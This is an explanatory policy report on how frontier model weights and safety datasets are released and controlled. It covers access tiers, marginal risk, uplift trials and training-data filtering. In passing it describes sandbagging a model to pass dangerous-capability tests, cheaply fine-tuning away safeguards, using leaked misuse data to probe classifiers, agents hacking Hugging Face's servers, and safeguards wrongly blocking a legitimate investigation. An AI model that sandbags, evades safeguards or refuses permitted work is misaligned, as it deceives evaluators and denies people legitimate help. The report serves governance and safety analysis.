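# Central custody versus distributed licensing for frontier model weights and safety datasets

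## What weights and safety datasets are, and the ways of holding them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A developer that trains one ends up with the model weights, which are a very large file of numbers, and often with safety datasets, which are collections of data about the harm the model could do if misused. Researchers, businesses and governments have good uses for both, but some people would use them to cause harm. There are two broad ways to govern who gets a copy. Under central custody, one body holds every authorised copy and decides who may use it. Under distributed licensing, many parties hold copies under legal terms that bind each of them.

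### Weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, with or without terms of use. Such models are often less open than "open source" traditionally implies, because their developers often withhold the training data and code.

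Suppose a company trains a language model called Heron, with 400 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so Heron takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than the largest Chinese training runs, which use roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

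Running Heron takes far less computation than training it. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so a million tokens of output, enough for several novels, need 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one part in 45 million of the training computation. The user needs the weights, a program that performs the multiplications in the right order, and hardware with enough memory. At two bytes per weight, the file is 800 gigabytes, more than any ordinary laptop can hold in memory. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) counts the necessary infrastructure as an access barrier in its own right, but users who can pay can rent suitable servers from cloud companies by the hour.

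Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, which can add abilities or weaken safeguards. Fine-tuning on ten million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations by the same rule, less than a millionth of the original training. Fine-tuning every weight takes more memory than running the model, but common methods avoid most of the extra memory use by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Özcan and colleagues add that people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and that standard evaluations often miss the change.

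Nearly all the expense lies in making the original, and copying it costs almost nothing. Heron's 800 gigabytes fit on a drive the size of a phone and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in under two hours. A copy is identical to the original, and a thief can take one without removing anything from the owner.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a weights file is both information that people can inspect and pass on and a tool that they can run. Withholding part of the information is a poor way to control the tool. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and could use it fully. No intermediate level of disclosure would have permitted only the good uses.

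### Three kinds of safety dataset

A safety dataset is data that people use to measure or reduce dangerous capabilities, or that they withhold from training because it could create them. The term covers three kinds of data, and a leak of each kind does different damage.

Hazardous data withheld from training is the most obviously sensitive kind of safety data. A developer might filter out detailed technical papers on making pathogens more dangerous, for example, hoping the model never learns the subject well. The filtering produces a list or collection of the removed material, and someone who obtains it can fine-tune an open-weight model on it to restore what the developer left out. Nobody can undo a leak of this collection, which saves a malicious reader the work of finding and sorting the papers even if the individual papers are already public.

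Tests of dangerous capabilities need to be kept secret, along with their answers, so that their results stay accurate. If the questions and answers reach the web, later models may train on them, and a high score could then reflect memory rather than ability. A developer could also train a model to do badly on known questions so that it passes as safe. Some tests measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with the sources they would otherwise use. Evaluators use uplift to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models, texts and tools already allow. A leaked test makes these estimates unreliable for every later model, often without anyone noticing. The test's owner can write new questions, but this takes experts' time. If the answers are themselves dangerous, a leak also spreads dangerous information.

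Developers train safeguards on examples of misuse, which include harmful requests, attempts to trick a model past its rules, and the labels or refusals that go with them. They use these examples to teach the model to refuse, or to train a classifier, which is a smaller, separate model that screens requests and answers. An attacker who has the examples knows what the safeguard was trained on, can use them to build a copy and test attacks on it, and can look for misuse the examples don't cover. If the examples include real users' conversations, a leak also breaches those users' privacy. The developer can respond by collecting new examples and retraining, provided the safeguard runs on the developer's own servers.

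Plenty of safety data needs no guarding. In May 2019 OpenAI published a large set of texts written by its language model GPT-2 so that others could learn to detect machine-written text.

### Two regimes, and two meanings of "licence"

Three questions separate central custody from distributed licensing: who holds copies, who decides on access, and what enforces the decision.

Under central custody, one body controls every copy. It may be the developer, a government agency or a trusted third party, and it may keep copies in several data centres. That body decides who gets access and can later reverse its decisions. Enforcement is mostly technical, because users without a copy depend on the custodian's servers, and the custodian can refuse their requests.

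Under distributed licensing, each licensed party has its own copy. The supplier decides once, before handing over the copy, whether to grant access. Enforcement afterwards depends on the law, so someone has to notice a breach, identify who is responsible, and find a court or agency able to act.

"Licence" has two meanings, which public debate often confuses. A private licence is a set of terms that a supplier writes and enforces, if at all, through contract or copyright. It may contain use restrictions, which forbid named uses such as weapons development. A government licence is an official permit without which a transfer or use is unlawful. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) is about private terms when it describes licensing for AI models as increasingly complex. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* uses the government sense when it announces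 that "the AI licensing regime is here". That article responded to a US demand in June 2026 for an export licence covering foreigners' use of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Governments can also combine the two. The options in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, include licensing the firms that receive weights, controlling exports, and having an agency review a developer's private licence before the weights are shared. China's draft export rules of October 2026 come close to this combination. ChinaTalk reports that signing a private licence for certain technologies with a foreign party already triggers a duty to register with the state.

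A government licence can therefore apply under more than one regime. The American demand applied to models that customers could only use on Anthropic's servers. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the Chinese draft would cover the weights of certain advanced models but not access through websites and programming interfaces. ChinaTalk notes that the draft also exempts technology that is already public. A licence can stop the first copy of the weights from leaving a country, but it can do little once they have been widely copied.

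### Six arrangements

Several arrangements lie between a locked server and a free download. Solaiman's gradient has six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The list below adapts these levels. It omits staged release, which is a timetable that can stop at any level. It also combines hosted and API access, adds the secure research environment, and divides downloads by what the recipient must do first.

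| Arrangement | Who holds copies | Who decides on access | What enforces the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | The developer | Its own security |
| Hosted access | The developer | The developer, account by account | Servers that can refuse a request |
| Secure research environment | The platform's operator | The operator or an approval panel | A platform that keeps files inside, plus a contract |
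| Download by verified users | The developer and each approved user | The developer, before the handover | Contract, and the users' own security |
| Download under use restrictions | Anyone who accepts the terms | In practice, the person downloading | Contract or copyright, if the developer finds a breach |
| Unrestricted release | Anyone | Nobody | Nothing specific to the model |

The top three rows are forms of central custody. Distributed licensing covers the rows from verified download to use restrictions. Unrestricted release has neither verification nor terms of use.

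In the first row of the table, Heron's developer keeps the model for internal use. The company can log every request, retrain the weights or delete them, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. They learn about it only through the company's own demonstrations, which Solaiman warns it can cherry-pick.

Next the company offers hosted access, which lets the public use Heron on the company's servers, through a web page or an API (application programming interface, a channel for requests from other software), without receiving the weights. The company still sees requests and answers, as far as its privacy promises allow. It can quickly tighten a filter, limit the number of requests, replace the model, or close any or all accounts. Shevlane describes how OpenAI sorted proposed uses of GPT-3, its 2020 model, into those it generally considered safe, those it forbade and those it judged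 case by case. The company can even let customers fine-tune Heron without giving them the weights, and vet each change. However, it can't take back the answers Heron has already given, and a rival who collects enough of them can train a model to imitate it.

Some research needs more access than asking a model questions can provide. A secure research environment is a controlled platform on which approved users analyse data without taking a copy away, and it works for weights as well as datasets. In one version Shevlane sketches, a researcher submits a program that examines the model's inner workings, the developer runs it, and only the results go back. Heron's developer can see what code ran, check what leaves, update the model between projects and end a project at will, but it cannot withdraw what the researcher has learned. This arrangement gives far fewer people a far deeper look than hosted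 access does, so the options in the table do not progress steadily from less to more open.

Testing Heron for dangerous capabilities is difficult when both the test questions and the model's weights are secret. The test's owner can send the questions to Heron's servers, where Heron's developer can record them, or the developer can send the weights to the test's owner, which creates a second copy of Heron. One solution is to run the test on a platform that both sides trust.

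The large change comes when verified users can download the weights. OpenAI did something like this in 2019 for the larger versions of GPT-2. An appendix to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement that research partners signed. They could use the model only for approved purposes and could not pass it on. They had to report on their research every four weeks and submit manuscripts for safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. The agreement ended automatically with the evaluation period. Under such terms, Heron's developer knows who has a copy and what each holder chooses to report. It can offer a corrected version but cannot alter copies already downloaded. It can demand deletion but has no sure way to check. Solaiman calls gated downloads technically unreliable, since a user can share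 a login or send the weights to a colleague, though she grants that gating is still a barrier. Software keys and encrypted weights may help, but Shevlane judges key systems less secure than keeping the model on a server.

With download under use restrictions, the developer keeps the licence terms but no longer vets users. It sees download counts and whatever users publish. It can write stricter terms for the next version and end the licence of any offender it identifies, but the offender's copy will still work. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

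After an unrestricted release, Heron's developer can take down its own download page, but other people's copies and modified versions remain. The developer learns about these the same way the public does.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available, because the developer can then no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down. For Heron, most of those powers end earlier, at the first verified download. The recipients at that stage are few and known, which is a real protection, but it depends on how they behave.

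A developer can choose different rows for different users. Managed access means giving access in tiers, based on the resource's risk and the user's verified legitimacy. The public might use Heron on a server, approved biologists might use it in a research environment, and a national laboratory might hold its own copy.

### From GPT-2 to the disputes of 2026

These distinctions developed through particular releases. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied misuse, detection and bias under the partnership scheme. *On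 the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to buy time. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors don't have to fear losing access after an unflattering finding.

We cannot tell from the evidence whether the delay prevented any harm. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse, though they acknowledged that states and skilled criminals would be hard to observe. OpenAI also did not have sole custody of the capability, because students at two universities replicated GPT-2 during those months. One student decided against publishing, and another group published partly to show that replication was feasible.

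Shevlane's chapter named the alternative "structured access", a controlled interaction between user and model that limits harmful use and also prevents the user from getting round the limits by modifying or reproducing the model. GPT-2 does not qualify, because OpenAI disclosed it selectively and the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its servers, was an early example of structured access. Shevlane also imagined a central hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use which capabilities. He took seriously the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

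In 2019 a company considered how much of its own model to publish, but by 2026 companies and governments were arguing over who should make that decision. A letter of 24 July urged US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models, and more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). China published its draft in October. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that in December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was asking US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models.

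## How releasing weights differs from publishing a text

The case for leaving open-weight models alone leans heavily on a comparison with publishing. Nobody needs a permit to print a chemistry textbook, and a model learns its chemistry from such books, so it seems odd to lock up the model and leave the books on the shelf. The comparison holds for some properties of weights and fails for others. (Whether American courts would protect weights as speech is a separate question, and a legal one.)

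### Dangerous information before AI models

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or help someone cause it. The hazard may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in just an idea, because a well-prepared person may need only to hear that something is possible. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which arises when someone points to a dangerous idea that is already public. An adversary must search countless ways of doing harm for the most effective ones, and anyone who singles those out does part of the search. Suppression can also backfire by drawing attention, as with *Spycatcher*, by Bostrom's account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

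A weights file fits this scheme awkwardly because it is a tool as well as information. Unlike a text, it can be run, and it then resembles what Bostrom called an information infrastructure misuse hazard, in which a system works as its makers intended but serves a harmful purpose. His examples were government databases and the records of internet companies.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Publication adds little to an attack if the attackers would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. It adds little to defence if no good fix exists, or if the fix costs too much to spread. The case for publishing is easiest to make for software flaws, because the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to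 fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI would be similarly hard to fix. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. They concluded, tentatively, that publication would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not consider economic and scientific benefits, so their conclusion does not settle whether to publish.

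In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a release makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a range of ability they call the Goldilocks zone. For weights, the zone depends largely on money, because weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train the model themselves.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) quotes a cloud price of $1.80 an hour in February 2024 for the 80-gigabyte version of the Nvidia A100 processor. If each processor does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training Heron, the invented model with 400 billion weights, takes 100 million processor-hours and costs $180 million. Running the finished model takes sixteen of these processors to provide enough memory, at about $29 an hour. Releasing the weights therefore lets people who can pay $29 an hour but not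 $180 million run Heron, which a paper on the training method would not.

### Weights and texts compared

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set open-weight models apart from closed ones. More people have access to them, users can customise them more freely, users can run and adapt them on their own machines, the developer cannot withdraw them, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate their use. A printed book shares all of these except customisation. It is widely available, people read it at home, and the publisher can neither recall it nor monitor how it is used. The list is a good guide to what a developer gives up by releasing weights, but weights differ from texts mostly in what a user can do with a copy.

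A text is useful only to a reader with the skill to apply it. Zhang divides an attacker's resources into technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A manual gives a beginner facts but little of an expert's judgement. A model can supply some of the missing knowledge and save time, but running it takes computing skill and money that reading a text does not.

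For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the added misuse risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, which releases open weights and so has an interest in that conclusion. But they also explain that the need for resources gives limited protection, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to download. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests.

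Unlike the reader of a text, someone using a model can describe what went wrong, or show it on video, and ask what to try next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The study tested advice, and good advice does not give a beginner the manual skill to carry it out. Texts do have one advantage for a malicious reader. If experts wrote and checked a manual, every line may be right, whereas a model can give a wrong answer that a beginner cannot spot.

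A user who fine-tunes a model starts with all its existing abilities and redirects them, whereas an edited text gains only what the editor puts in. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight model for under $200 of computing.

Users can also connect a model to other software and let it work as an agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps, which a text cannot do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents that operate biological design tools and laboratory equipment, and CBS News reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers. This ability is useful to defenders too. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate the break-in, because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models misclassified its investigation as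 an attack and blocked it.

Someone who wants to apply a manual in a hundred places at once has to find a hundred people to read it and do the work, but the holder of Heron's weights can copy the file and rent more processors. At the 2024 price, a million tokens of output cost about $4 of processor time if the processors stay fully busy, and several times that if they don't. This is why Tse and colleagues worry about disinformation and phishing, which both depend on producing large amounts of varied material cheaply.

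Nobody can recall a text or a set of weights once copies have spread. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Removing a file from the main download sites still deters casual users, whether the file contains weights or a document.

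Before publication, a text is harder to contain than model weights, because a visitor can memorise a one-page recipe but not Heron's 800 gigabytes.

An accurate recipe also stays accurate. The genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which Bostrom lists among those in the public domain, will be as correct in fifty years as it is now. A model, however, soon falls behind its successors. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. An old model can still do everything it could at release, and perhaps more with better tools, so if it was dangerous in itself, the arrival of a better model does not make it safe. But a custodian may need to guard weights only until defences are ready or others have caught up, whereas a recipe has to be guarded indefinitely.

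### Marginal risk

These properties do not show how much harm a particular release would do. Kapoor and colleagues propose estimating its marginal risk in six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The next two steps are to describe the risk that exists without open-weight models and the defences already in place against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the existing risk, assesses how easily new or improved defences could counter the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

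The paper judges the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for finding security flaws, because attackers and defenders had both used automated tools to do this for years. It reaches the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone or laptop, and victims had already been harmed. The paper also checks seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and finds six of the studies incomplete.

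The judgement on security flaws dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face cast doubt on that assumption, although they came from a company that keeps its leading models closed.

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness by marginal risk, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Analysts may get different answers if they compare a new open-weight model with web search, with closed models, or with the open-weight models already available. The choice of baseline matters most over a series of releases. If each of ten models adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it, each looks acceptable beside its predecessor, but the tenth leaves the risk 63% higher than at the start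 (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues warn about this build-up.

Shevlane and Dafoe proposed in 2020 that researchers disregard the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sound advice for anyone writing a rule for all developers, but less helpful to a single developer, who cannot bind the others and may give up the benefits of release without preventing much harm. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

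### "It is already on the internet"

According to a familiar objection, releasing a model's weights adds nothing, because the model learned any dangerous knowledge it has from texts that were already available. The concept of marginal risk makes this objection precise. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of language models that produce accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but people can also find that information online.

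The objection is too broad if taken literally, because a player can know the rules of chess without knowing the winning moves that follow from them. Casper and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models can infer general knowledge that their training data only implies. For example, if one catalogue states that a part fits machine A, and another that machines A and B have the same mounting, a model may conclude that the part fits machine B, even if no text it learned from says so. They leave open whether dangerous abilities could emerge in this way from data that a filter had passed as harmless.

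Models also help people find and understand information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that novices can reach relevant information and put it in context faster with a model than with internet searches. This is close to Bostrom's attention hazard, except that the adversary no longer has to wait for someone to draw attention to the best method. He can ask the model for a shortlist and an explanation of anything he doesn't understand.

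A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that a lack of information was what held people back. This objection carries real weight for weapons that someone has to build, but very little for harm that takes place entirely on computers. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures, and some experts think these remain serious obstacles for novices. Trials of how much models help beginners have given mixed results. The objection is stronger on materials than on skill, because models can now supply some of the practical know-how that people usually learn in a laboratory. Many other kinds of harm require no laboratory work, including cyberattacks, where the weapon is code, and sexual fakery, where the finished product is an image.

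### Datasets

People can read and search a safety dataset as they would a text, but they can also train a model on it and so turn it into a capability. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, and that removing whole scientific fields from the pretraining data makes a model's safeguards more durable. Experiments have tested how far retraining on the removed material undoes these safeguards.

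Tse and colleagues point out that even a model with filtered training data can use hazardous text that someone gives it, for instance by connecting the model to a searchable library. A leaked dataset, like any other text, can therefore become more dangerous as models improve, even if its contents stay the same.

An answer key, by contrast, does harm mainly by invalidating a test. Suppose a model could answer 40% of the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge without the key, but has memorised the answers to half the test. Its expected score is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40%, or 70%, so the evaluator will overestimate its capability. Outsiders can estimate the overlap between the test and the training data if they have information about that data, as Kapoor and colleagues note, but developers of open-weight models commonly withhold it.

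### The same knowledge in three forms

The repair of mechanical tower clocks serves as a harmless example. A retired repairer writes a 30-page article about it. A museum compiles a dataset of 20,000 records, each describing a fault and its repair in about 500 tokens, or ten million tokens in total. Heron's developer then fine-tunes Heron on the dataset. The table gives costs in processor time at the 2024 price. It shows the model twice because the developer can either host it or release it.

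| Form | Who could use it | Cost to the user | What a custodian could still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article, once published | Mainly people who already repair machinery | A few hours of reading | New downloads from its own site |
| Dataset on a controlled platform | Approved researchers | Time spent on approval and analysis | Taking a copy away, and further access |
| Dataset, once copied | Repairers who search it, and anyone who can fine-tune a model or connect one to it | About $120 to fine-tune Heron | New downloads from its own site |
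| Model on the developer's servers | Anyone with an account, including beginners | Under a cent for a 2,000-token answer, before the developer's profit | Any request, from any user |
| Model, once released | Anyone who can rent servers, or who finds someone else hosting it | About $29 an hour for a private copy | New downloads from its own site |

The $120 excludes the cost of failed attempts and the wages of whoever does the work. It also applies only if the user already has Heron's original weights. If Heron were available only on its developer's servers, the user would have to ask the developer to fine-tune it, and the developer could refuse. The damage a leaked dataset can do therefore depends partly on which weights are already in circulation.

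A beginner using the article to fix a tower clock that loses ten minutes a day has to work out which of the 30 pages applies. If he uses the model instead, he can upload a photograph of the mechanism, get a likely cause and ask what to do about it. He still has to climb the tower, find a replacement for a part that nobody has made for a century, and fit it without bending anything.

While the developer hosts the model, it keeps all the controls that come with hosted access. For example, CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported the accounts. Once a copy has left the developer's hands, someone else may still be able to monitor its use. Kapoor and colleagues observe that companies that host open-weight models know which ones they are running, and that the developer may be able to arrange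 some monitoring with them. Neither the developer nor a hosting company can monitor a user who runs the clock model on his own hardware.

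## Experiments on uplift, safeguards and withheld data

The clock example assumes that a beginner gets further with a model than with an article. Researchers have tested the same assumption in biology, where misuse could kill a great many people. They give some participants a language model and internet access, and others only internet access. Both groups can access most published texts, so the difference in their results is an estimate of what the model adds.

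### Plans and test questions

The first trials tested only planning. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, compared attack plans by 36 people, from novices to experts. Scores fell slightly with one model and rose slightly with another, but neither change was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the trial measured the effect of refusals as well as the models' knowledge. In the same year OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Models have improved so much since then that neither result is strong evidence about current ones.

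*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from mid-2025. Its 57 novices worked at a computer on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written problems, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the coding problems, and each had models either for all of them or for none. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

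The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, a few novices found some of the questions posted online, and everyone knew which group they were in. These flaws probably do not account for a fourfold difference. But one group can score several times higher than another and still score low. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that on a virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22% and novices with models 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models working alone often beat novices using them. The novices evidently asked the wrong questions or chose badly among the answers.

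### A trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested manual skill as well as knowledge in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to a group with models and 76 to a group with only the internet. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

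The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. They received a goal for each task and an inventory that included materials they did not need, and had to work out the rest. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

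The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

This result is nearly uninformative because the trial had only nine successes. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If three more people in the model group had finished, its rate would have been 9.1%, or 1.4 times the other group's. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

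Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The upper end of the interval is the same as for the main result by coincidence.

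If 20 in 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that 28 could complete it with a model, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. A regulator therefore cannot be confident that models increase success by 40%, or rule out that they double it. The interval makes a tenfold effect on a single task very unlikely for the models and users studied. Even that conclusion is less firm than it looks, because the team chose the analysis after seeing the results.

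Other measures favoured the model group, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. However, excluding the people who dropped out undoes some of the balance created by randomisation, and among so many comparisons one or two will look impressive by chance.

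The trial also produced evidence on why the models did not help more. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task, so although the model group first requested materials sooner, it was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. In the model group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image for analysis, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. One of the researchers, Joe Torres, told Hindustan Times that models would produce answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, also found frequent incorrect advice and suggested that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

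Better models would change little if poor manual skill were the whole problem, but if wrong answers were a large part of it, the same trial with better models might have a different result, and the 2025 result will soon be out of date.

Participants in the study by Hong and colleagues had some things easier than an attacker would. The laboratory was already stocked, so nobody had to buy anything suspicious, and the tasks were separate exercises, some of them simplified, rather than one continuous project. In other ways the participants had it harder, because they worked alone, could not study at home and had only eight weeks. It is difficult to say which differences matter more.

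In a companion survey to the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the gap between the groups was smaller than predicted. This is a reason for caution about estimates of uplift that rest on expert opinion alone.

### Trials with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, but some newer trials test written work instead. In April 2026 Anthropic described several in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

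Twelve biologists using Mythos Preview, with its safeguards removed, averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The six with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group, but nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 as the threshold for a notable capability. The model running alone as an agent averaged 4.0 failures over five attempts, so the biologists do not seem to have added much.

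These groups are small, and the averages vary for reasons unrelated to the models. In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using its successor, but they also had an extra day to fit in their 16 hours. Anthropic acknowledges that even a perfect protocol for this virus would be hard for an expert to carry out.

More than a dozen specialists also tested how much Mythos Preview could help with biological or chemical weapons. Their median rating was two on a scale of zero to four, meaning that the model gave specific information and saved an expert meaningful time. Several thought it helped most with subjects the user knew least about. One cautioned that people who know little about a subject also have trouble seeing the model's mistakes, which is consistent with the laboratory trial.

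### Leaving data out of training

People with modest resources can remove safeguards that were added to an open-weight model after training. Developers who filter dangerous material out of the training data hope that the effect will be harder to remove. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), tested whether it is, using language models with 6.9 billion weights.

Filtering lowered the models' scores on questions about dangerous biology. Restoring the lost performance took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added later. Even so, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such run at only about $50, assuming that the user already has suitable data. Nobody has shown that the same number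 of tokens would be enough for Heron, which has 58 times as many weights. If it were, the run would cost about $3,700 at the 2024 price, compared with $180 million for the original training.

Developers of biological models also use filtering. Evo 2 is a language model trained on genomes instead of prose. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting how well altered versions of viruses that infect humans would function.

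Black and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the paper by Bloomfield and colleagues, fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses. The model became better at predicting other such sequences left out of the fine-tuning, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, we cannot tell what share of the lost ability came back, because there is no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data to compare it with.

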